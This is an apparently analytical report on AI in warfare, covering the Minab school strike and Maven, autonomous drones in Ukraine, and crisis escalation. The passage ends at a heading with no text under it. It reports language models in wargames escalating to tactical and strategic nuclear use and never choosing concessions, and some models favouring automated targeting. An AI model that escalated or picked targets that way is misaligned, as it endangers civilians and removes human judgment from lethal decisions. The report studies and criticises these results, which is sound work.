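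The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area was visible in 2017. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

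NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with a 2018 commercial image that showed a football pitch and playground markings. The staff's image may have been older or less clear than the report implies.

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October. The findings are known mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians, and excessive reliance on AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of a civilian-harm team had reviewed the site. Some staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.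 Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Accounts of the AI's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI decided on its own to attack the school.

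These accounts are partly compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and the software may only have passed it on. If staff then skipped a check because they expected Maven to warn them, they made an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure that kind of error, so its fairly reassuring result does not apply to the failure that officials describe at Minab.

### How many minutes each target gets

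The time available for checking depends on the number of reviewers and targets:

minutes per target = 1,440 × reviewers on duty ÷ targets in 24 hours

Twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours could spend about 29 person-minutes on each of 1,000 targets. The figure of 20 is an assumption, because the number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war is not public.

| Targets in 24 hours | 20 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
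|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57.6 minutes | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Even these figures are optimistic. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts, and the calculation leaves no time for meals, meetings or handovers. If two people must check each target separately, each check can take only half as long.

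When reviewers must check more targets in the same total time, wrong strikes can increase faster than the number of targets. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are wrong. With 1,000 targets, reviewers have 29 minutes for each and might catch 80% of the 20 errors, leaving four. With 5,000 targets, they have about six minutes for each and might catch only 40% of the 100 errors, leaving 60. Five times as many targets would then lead to fifteen times as many wrong strikes. These catch rates are invented, and no published combat data show the real ones.

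Planners can review fixed sites before a war starts. Two weeks of work by the same 20-person shifts would add almost seven hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. That time doesn't help a reviewer who has only an old picture and a wrong label, but a reviewer with a recent picture might spot a playground in two minutes. Maven is attractive because it reduces staffing, but the people cut may include those who would have checked for such errors.

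The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza are far shorter than any figure in the table. Twenty reviewers would have to handle 86,400 targets a day before they had only 20 seconds for each. The number of targets alone would not explain such short reviews, so if the reports are accurate, the cause was probably very few reviewers or a decision not to check further.

### Control before the attack

Some people think it is a mistake to rely on last-minute human approval at all. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that such approval is least reliable when the stakes and pace are highest. People can usually see and reverse an error in traffic management, but in combat they have less time, worse information and often no way to undo a mistake.

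Santoro gives the example of soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. When one appears, they risk killing a harmless driver if they fire and letting an attacker through if they don't. He argues that commanders should decide beforehand how to balance these risks, within the law, and build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing each shot. Critics say that combat is too unpredictable for this, but Santoro replies that a frightened person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

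His argument is strong for missile defence, where the officer sees much the same data as the computer and the enemy sets the pace, but weaker for planned strikes on buildings. At Minab, people had recorded information that the targeting database lacked, and officials said that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for checks. Watching the system's overall performance would probably not have revealed one school among 1,000 targets. Such monitoring might have helped with the Patriots, since ten days passed between the two shootdowns.

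Those who want to keep human approval suggest improving the conditions in which people give it, for example with a better interface. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such warnings seem more useful than explanations of why a target is valid, because they direct attention to possible errors. But staff could also miss errors if they assume that a target without a warning is valid.

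Training may also help, depending on what it teaches. The Patriot crews were trained to trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could do harm if it gives officers confidence in AI without teaching them its limits. Airport security services test their staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Armies could place known schools and hospitals in practice target lists and count how many their reviewers miss. Regular tests would also show whether supervising machines for long periods was eroding the reviewers' skills.

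Attacking fewer targets would leave more time for each. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that might find 100 targets in a year, while software could find 50 in a day. Among other remedies, he and Shany consider limiting software-assisted strikes that risk civilian harm to high-value targets, or presuming such strikes unlawful when the expected harm exceeds a fixed level. They accept that "high-value" is hard to define and that such rules might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

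A limit on targets may let mobile launchers escape, but commanders could avoid this by applying it only to buildings. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only institutional commitment. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams support that view.

Rules set in advance can also make human review more useful. For example, a commander could order the system to hold back a strike on any building until a person had compared a satellite picture of it from the past month with an older one. The rule would delay some strikes, especially in cloudy weather, but with it, reviewers at Minab would have had a good chance of seeing the football pitch.

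## How weapons behave when the link to their operators is cut

Careful checks before an attack achieve little if the drone then loses contact with its operator and hits something else. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and jamming is the most common practical reason for letting a machine carry out the last step of an attack. How much control people lose depends on whether the machine finishes an attack that a person started or searches for a target itself.

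### Holding a target and searching for one

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching its camera feed on a screen. The signal tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers that protect the target. With machine guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, looks for the same pattern in each new picture and steers towards it, without having to recognise the pattern as a vehicle.

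A drone that searches for targets by itself must recognise a type of object, such as a truck, and decide whether to attack one that no person has seen.

Some drones also navigate without satellite signals. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that find their position by comparing roads, rivers and landscape contours with stored satellite images. This method helps a drone reach its target but does not select the target.

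| What the drone does without a link | What people have chosen | What the machine chooses | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to fixed coordinates | The exact point | The steering | Human-led |
| Holds a target that a pilot marked | The individual object | The final approach | Hybrid |
| Looks for a type of object at one site | The site and the type | The individual object | Machine-led, within tight limits |
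| Searches a wide area | The area, the time and the permitted targets | Whether to attack, and what | Machine-led |

Machine guidance covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 25 m/s, a drone flies that distance in 4 to 40 seconds. A drone that searched for 20 minutes at the same speed would fly 30 km and, with a camera covering a strip 200 m wide, inspect 6 square kilometres. A child can walk up to a truck the pilot has marked within 40 seconds, but the pilot saw the scene shortly before. The searching drone may pass hundreds of objects that nobody has looked at.

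The distinction is less clear when the software loses its target. Suppose smoke hides the marked truck for three seconds, and then two trucks come out of it. If the program selects the one that more closely matches the marked truck, it makes a small choice itself. One designer might make the drone abandon the attack, while another might let it attack any truck nearby, which would amount to searching for a target.

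### What the two armies use

Weapons that keep tracking a target chosen by a human are much more common than weapons that search for their own. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on Ukraine's short-range attack drones to 2025 and on its longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Russia has similar weapons. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that Russian developers had started serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. The developers say it strikes autonomously after its operators have determined the target.

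Neither army appears to publish how many of its drones carry such software. *Ukranian Drones*, an undated reposted article, says that drones under full human control are far more abundant than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds.

Evidence that weapons search for targets on their own comes mainly from tests and makers' claims. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). A developer quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* claims that his company's drones can land, wait for an aircraft or convoy and then attack it by themselves, but his claim does not show how often soldiers use this function.

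An army can sometimes counter jamming without handing control to the weapon. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reported that countermeasures to these drones were already in development.

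### The claimed gain in hit rates

The best-known figures on machine guidance come from Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes her as writing that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" from 10–20% to around 70–80%. *Engines of war*, an article about her findings, attributes the lower rate to manually piloted drones. At that rate a unit would need five to ten drones per hit on average, compared with fewer than two with autonomous navigation.

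The figures are rough. Bondar summarises the gain as three- to four-fold, but that fits only the top of the old range. A rise from 20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 4-fold gain, while a rise from 10% would be seven- to eight-fold. Several outlets have repeated the numbers, but they all rely on CSIS, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

The rate also depends on which drones it includes. Suppose 40 of every 100 drones break down, get lost or are shot down before the final approach. Guidance over the last 500 metres can help only the other 60, so it can't raise the overall rate above 60%. A rate of 70–80% would have to exclude the earlier losses or include gains from better navigation. Crews with the new equipment may also be more skilled or have easier targets. A fair test would give the guidance software to randomly chosen crews, expose all crews to the same jamming and count every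 launch. No independent test of this kind appears to be public.

Official statistics leave a similar gap. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025, according to Biggs (2026), in *Ukraine says drone campaign logged nearly 820,000 verified strikes in 2025*. That total doesn't show how many strikes were attempted, which would be about 4.1 million at a 20% success rate or 1.1 million at 75%.

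Even a reliable hit rate would not measure discrimination. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck and the software guides the weapon into it, the strike still counts as a hit. CSIS also says that recognition software can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive people, which would improve discrimination, but that it needs constant new data as the enemy adapts.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

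The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that on 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published the claim that ten Ukrainian drones had attacked without a human in the loop. The claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy and concerns a test in about mid-2024, so it is poor evidence of how Ukraine fights now.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their own link near the front-line town of Chasiv Yar and searched for targets with onboard software, so the test also had little to do with jamming. People had chosen the area and started the search, which makes this the machine-led mode with very loose limits. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

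Nobody watched the attacks, because the drones sent back no video. According to a summary of the interview, AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*, piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The bodies are the only reported observation, and that report relies on Kokhanovskyy's word. Both armies were shelling the area heavily that year, so the soldiers may have died earlier or from something else. Pictures of the same ground just before the launch would have helped to settle this.

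If two of the ten drones hit soldiers, the other eight may have struck trees or wrecks, or crashed without finding anything. That success rate would be no better than that of manually piloted drones in the CSIS figures.

Two days after the interview appeared, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) stated the claim more firmly, saying that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed them, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. A Ukrainian commander told *New Scientist* that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools.

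Ukraine's official position is not entirely clear either. Small Wars Journal reports that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, but the defence ministry describes drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach. The two statements are compatible only if the prohibition covers choosing the target but not steering the drone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

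The evidence for the July strike is much better. Kramer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station on 6 July, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people.

Reporters photographed small Nvidia computers in the debris of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Those two drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Outsiders did not check parts from the fatal drone. Ukrainian officials said its computer was not encrypted and reported finding terrain pictures for navigation and code that identified the types of object the drone would attack, such as propane tanks.

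The officials and several drone experts inferred from this that people had chosen the station and the software had chosen the exact target, probably the tanks. The drones had no antennas, which suggests that nobody was steering them. But as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone on a preprogrammed route wouldn't need antennas either. The Nvidia computer could also have been used only for navigation. The code is the strongest evidence, though it shows what the drone could do, not what it was doing when it hit the wall. A flight log might settle that, but none appears to be public.

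If the reconstruction is right, the three people died because the drone missed, not because its software misidentified them. Better recognition software would probably not have saved them, since people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a working camera might have avoided the wall or noticed the student, but might also have attacked anyway. UN investigators found in 2025 that Russian pilots in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on camera.

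People had apparently chosen the city, the site and the kind of object to attack, although headlines called the drone "fully autonomous" or "guided entirely by AI". It might even count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, since the tanks at one petrol station resemble a "specific target group" that an operator selected. That depends on when the recognition software started working. If the drone could have attacked any propane tank it passed on the way, the operator had selected only a general class of target.

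### The oil depot in Latvia

The Latvian case has the least certain cause. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) reports that radar detected drones arriving from Russia on 7 May. Two crashed in Latvia and a third left again. Responders found drone debris and four damaged tanks, all empty, at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The ministry was still looking for the second crash site when it published this account, but police said both drones had hit the depot, according to Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*.

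Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. He said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry instead said it had detected six drones in Latvian airspace and shot one down after it entered Russia (The Moscow Times, *Russian military accuses Ukraine of launching drone attacks from Latvian airspace*, 2026).

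Neither account explains why the drones hit oil tanks. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that onboard AI might have guided them there, noting that both had the same point of impact and that the tanks look like targets in Russia, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). He offered this as one possible explanation, and nobody has officially confirmed it.

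The shared point of impact is weak evidence for his idea. False satellite signals can make a drone miscalculate its position. If two drones were aiming for the same coordinates and made the same error, they would also have come down in the same place.

The location is more suggestive. *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) counts incidents since the start of 2025. If fuel tanks or similarly conspicuous objects covered one part in 10,000 of the region, the chance that at least one of 24 drones landing at random would hit one is about 0.24%. The one-in-10,000 share is invented, but pure chance looks unlikely. Recognition software could explain the hit, as could Russian operators using false signals to steer the drones towards the depot.

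If Kairišs is right, the case reveals a weakness in the machine-led mode. People control a searching weapon partly by limiting where it can operate, as both the Pentagon's directive and the ICRC's proposal require. But the weapon can stay within that area only if it calculates its position correctly. A drone whose navigation system wrongly places it over a Russian refinery may start its search over Latvia, even with its rules intact. The jamming that gives armies a reason to delegate can therefore also make the limits they set less effective. Navigation by landmarks would help, provided the drone stops its attack when the ground doesn't match its stored pictures.

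The evidence that could settle the question may remain secret. The police passed the case to Latvia's State Security Service, which does not appear to have published a finding. After another Ukrainian drone strayed into Latvia in August, the Latvian Ministry of Defence withheld the drone's model in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) so as not to affect Ukraine's operations.

### Discrimination at the front and in towns

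None of the three cases shows a machine distinguishing fighters from civilians. Kokhanovskyy's drones apparently made no such distinction, since he expected everything in the area to be a target. As with the ship-hunting weapon in busy waters, the error rate depends on the surroundings. A program that can't tell soldiers from civilians will seem precise on a stretch of front where 98% of the people are soldiers, but only because the commander chose that area. In a town, it will attack mostly civilians.

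That choice is also less safe than it sounds. In the spring of 2024, several hundred of Chasiv Yar's roughly 12,000 prewar residents still lived there. Some soldiers at the front are on the drone's own side, and others may be wounded or surrendering. Limiting the search to vehicles would remove some of these risks, but both armies use civilian cars and vans near the front, as do volunteers evacuating residents.

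Even when software correctly identifies an object in a town, that is often not enough to establish that attacking it would be lawful. A propane tank looks the same whether it supplies a barracks or a row of kitchens. Someone needs to know who uses the tank, which usually requires information from outside the image.

To judge these weapons, outsiders would need to know how many searches ended in an attack on the wrong object, how many failed and how often a drone correctly held back. Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published such counts. The counts are hard to collect because a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log, and an attack drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes. Investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical. Independent testers could fill part of the gap by flying unarmed drones over a range with military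 vehicles, civilian cars, wrecks and decoys, and recording which objects the drones select.

### Keeping a person's choice or replacing it

On one reading, machine guidance protects human control, because a person chooses the target and the software prevents jamming from undoing that choice. It could also reduce accidental harm. At a 15% success rate, an army needs about 667 drones for 100 hits, and the other 567 crash or explode elsewhere. At 75%, it needs about 133, and 33 go astray. Some experts cited by Kramer go further and argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because an unguided bomb or shell can't detect what it is about to hit.

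This is a good argument for letting a drone stay on a target its operator has already marked when the link is cut, though part of the benefit would disappear if cheaper hits led the army to attack more often. It doesn't apply to a drone that finds its own target, because no human has chosen a particular object for the software to stay on.

Guidance can instead be read as a step towards unsupervised search. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have admitted. A drone that already recognises vehicles and highlights them for its pilot could attack one with the same camera and computer after a software change. Small Wars Journal warns that armies can spread such updates across many units faster than they can revise their rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence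 minister, told the *Times* that Ukraine had also tested an entirely autonomous system.

The step is technically small, but it is not inevitable. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets. That danger is one source of pressure to take the step, but relay drones can let pilots work further from the front.

The two readings imply different designs for a drone that has lost both its link and its marked target. If the aim is to preserve a person's choice, the drone should abandon the attack. If armies start to accept drones that pick a similar target instead, the second reading will have been right. Ukrainian investigators claim to have read the target list on a captured Russian drone, so inspectors may sometimes be able to check recovered weapons for this behaviour, until makers encrypt the data on them.

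## Whether machine control makes crises escalate

A drone that hits the wrong target during a war does harm, but on a disputed border in peacetime the same mistake could start a war. Such crises are the hardest test for the idea that machine control should rise with the intensity of a conflict, because they involve little violence but very high stakes.

### Four ways a crisis could get out of hand

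Two automated defences can react to each other. Suppose each side's rule is to answer every hostile act with 20% more force than it has just faced. After 13 replies, the force is more than ten times the original (1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7). Officers who take an hour over each reply reach that point in 13 hours, which gives a minister time to step in, while computers that take two seconds reach it in 26 seconds. If the rule is instead to reply with 20% less force each time, the exchange dies away, and computers end it sooner than people would. Whether the exchange escalates therefore depends on the rules, but speed removes the chance to correct bad ones.

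Financial markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. The fall in an important futures contract stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, but two rival navies have no equivalent authority to impose a pause on them.

Faster machine decisions also take away time that people sometimes use to set aside their own rules. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. President Kennedy and his advisers had planned to bomb a missile site if this happened, but he chose to wait, and the next day the Soviet leader agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Software that followed the plan would have bombed the site. RAND, an American policy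 research organisation, also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

An opponent may be unable to tell why a machine acted. A ship may fire a missile because a minister ordered it, because a programmer wrote a rule last year that triggered it, or because of a fault, and the missile looks the same to the other side in each case. This uncertainty can sometimes help, because a government that wants to avoid war can accept the excuse that the software failed, although a government that attacked on purpose can also offer that excuse.

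Fast weapons can create pressure to strike first. Suppose, for illustration, that a government expects to lose 60 units in a war if it attacks first and 100 if the enemy does. Attacking first reduces its expected losses only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. If fast drone swarms reduced its losses from attacking first to 30 and raised its losses from being attacked to 120, this threshold would fall to 25%. Each government would also know that its rival's threshold had fallen. Automated defence can have the opposite effect. If it reduced the losses from being attacked from 100 to 70 in the original example, the threshold would rise from 60% to about 86%.

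### A stray drone between two patrols

Suppose two navies, North and South, each have a crewed patrol ship near a disputed line, and the ships are 10 km apart. A Northern surveillance drone 5 km from the Southern ship malfunctions and flies towards it at 50 m/s.

Under the machine-led rules, each ship's computer aims its fire-control radar, which guides missiles, at any aircraft within 5 km. It also jams any such radar aimed at its own side's aircraft. If the other side jams the ship's radar, the computer shoots the aircraft down. If the other side destroys one of its side's aircraft, the computer fires at the ship responsible.

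| Time | Human-led rules | Machine-led rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | South's officer notices the drone | South's computer aims its fire-control radar at the drone |
| 2 seconds | The officer checks its course | North's computer jams the radar |
| 4 seconds | The officer tells the captain | South's computer fires at the drone |
| 10 seconds | The captain calls the Northern ship by radio | The drone is destroyed, and North's computer fires at the Southern ship |
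| 45 seconds | North replies that it has lost control of the drone | North's missile hits the ship and kills sailors, unless South's defences stop it |
| 70 seconds | The captain shoots the drone down, 1.5 km from the ship | South's computer has already fired back |
| Next day | Diplomats exchange protests | Two governments must decide whether they are at war |

Each of the machine-led rules looks defensible by itself. If only a person could order fire at a crewed ship, the sequence would stop at 10 seconds with the loss of one drone, the same loss as under human-led rules. The danger therefore comes mainly from automatic retaliation, not from automatic defence against drones. However, this limit would also make North's ship respond more slowly to a real attack.

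The human-led version also assumes that the crews stay calm and the radio works. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though they had several minutes to decide.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that tested some of these ideas. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, American and Japanese warships near the disputed Senkaku Islands set their missile defences to fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it.

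After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, said the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

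RAND distinguishes who makes the decisions from who is physically exposed to attack. Its analysis covers two of the four combinations below, and the other two entries are inferences from the same reasoning.

| | Mostly machines exposed | Mostly people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Escalation least likely (the United States and Japan in the game) | Time to reconsider, but each loss creates pressure to retaliate |
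| **Machines decide** | More unexpected acts, but the first losses are equipment | Escalation most likely (China in the game) |

The game supports this analysis only weakly. It was a single playthrough, not a controlled comparison, and the two sides differed in both respects at once. China also began with the more aggressive aim of imposing its will on the region. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what people assumed about them. The side that kept people in charge also took the first lethal action.

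However, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the combination that RAND considers safer left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which largely decided when to escalate. Players also used autonomy settings to signal resolve. A captain who switches a ship to automatic fire is in effect promising to shoot, because the enemy can no longer hope that the captain will hesitate. The signal works only if the enemy knows about the setting and believes it is real.

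### Lost drones and lost crews

There is better evidence that uncrewed systems calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same simulated crisis with several groups of national security professionals. An enemy shot down an American military aircraft, and he randomly varied whether it had a crew. Players who had lost a drone responded with more restraint than those who had lost a crewed aircraft. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

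He proposes two reasons. A lost drone gives leaders less practical need to weaken the enemy or defend their reputation, and it causes less of the anger that makes people more willing to take risks for revenge.

Real incidents fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes but called them off at the last moment, saying they might kill about 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

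The World (2022) says a wider war was avoided in 2019 because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, but the incident also shows the value of a pause. An automatic system with approved targets would have needed a separate rule to weigh 150 deaths against one drone.

Restraint after drone losses could also encourage governments to take more risks. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft has a 20% chance of leading to serious retaliation and losing a drone has a 4% chance. If a government flies so many more missions with drones that it loses five drones for every crewed aircraft it would have lost, the expected number of serious retaliations is the same. Lin-Greenberg's experiment measures the response to one shootdown, not how often shootdowns happen.

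The drones in his study were remotely piloted, so people still made the decisions. This makes the results compatible with RAND's warning about machine decisions. The results support using uncrewed aircraft to patrol a tense border, but not letting the aircraft decide whether to shoot.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested what AI would decide by giving language models the role of a government or its advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated similar teams. Both played advisers to the US president in a crisis near Taiwan. They first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

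The players could choose among 21 actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the experts most closely. It chose 16 of the actions about as often as they did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models' choices barely changed even when the researchers told them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models were poor at representing how different people would act.

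Telling the human experts that the weapon was more or less accurate, or that its crew was better or worse trained, had no detectable effect on their choices. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. But if the finding holds, having people set the rules for using a weapon does not ensure that the rules suit its accuracy or its crew's training.

The game cannot show a spiral of escalation, because the first set of choices did not affect the second. It also doesn't clearly show whether machines are more aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an AI council with a human one in another simulated Taiwan crisis. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. The human council sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on a satellite an act of war, and China backed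 down. One outcome for each council is little evidence, but it shows why counting aggressive moves is not enough, since caution can also lead to war if an opponent takes advantage of it.

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested agents based on five language models and found that several tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

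In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's random accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum.

The rules partly explain these results. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians. The rules therefore rewarded a model for going one step higher than it predicted its opponent would go. But they did not make nuclear use inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an alliance crisis,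 neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

In Payne's games, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a time limit. Its median peak was 900 in those games, compared with 175 in open-ended ones, on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios. Still, an army that tested a model only in exercises without time pressure could misjudge the advice it would give in the last hour of a crisis.

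Payne had no human players for comparison, so the 95% figure does not show that machines are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Newer models have also replaced those he tested. A critic in War on the Rocks argues that the study reveals more about how language models behave in games than about nuclear crises between humans. That is a fair objection to using the results to predict what presidents would do, but it matters much less to a government deciding whether to take a model's advice.

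Nobody yet knows why the models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own game between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. Possible causes include the models' training, their instructions and the scoring. Researchers could start by repeating Payne's games, adding only a large penalty for civilian deaths.

### The Petrov incident

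Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

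Petrov's case shows that a person can correct a machine by using knowledge it lacks, such as an idea of what a real attack would look like. It does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story depends on his own later accounts, in which he said that he had been far from certain. It is also a single success, and a less sceptical officer might have passed the warning on. The same scepticism might also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack.

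Scepticism like Petrov's is easier to justify in quiet times than in a crisis. Suppose a system gives one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year. Only about 0.1% of alarms are then real. In a crisis month with a 5% chance of attack, about 38% of alarms would be real, even with the same rate of false alarms. An officer who dismissed every alarm in quiet times would almost always be right, but doing so in such a crisis would be a terrible risk.

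Independent sensors are a better safeguard than one officer's instinct. In 1979 an American warning centre displayed a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

### Nuclear command and human control

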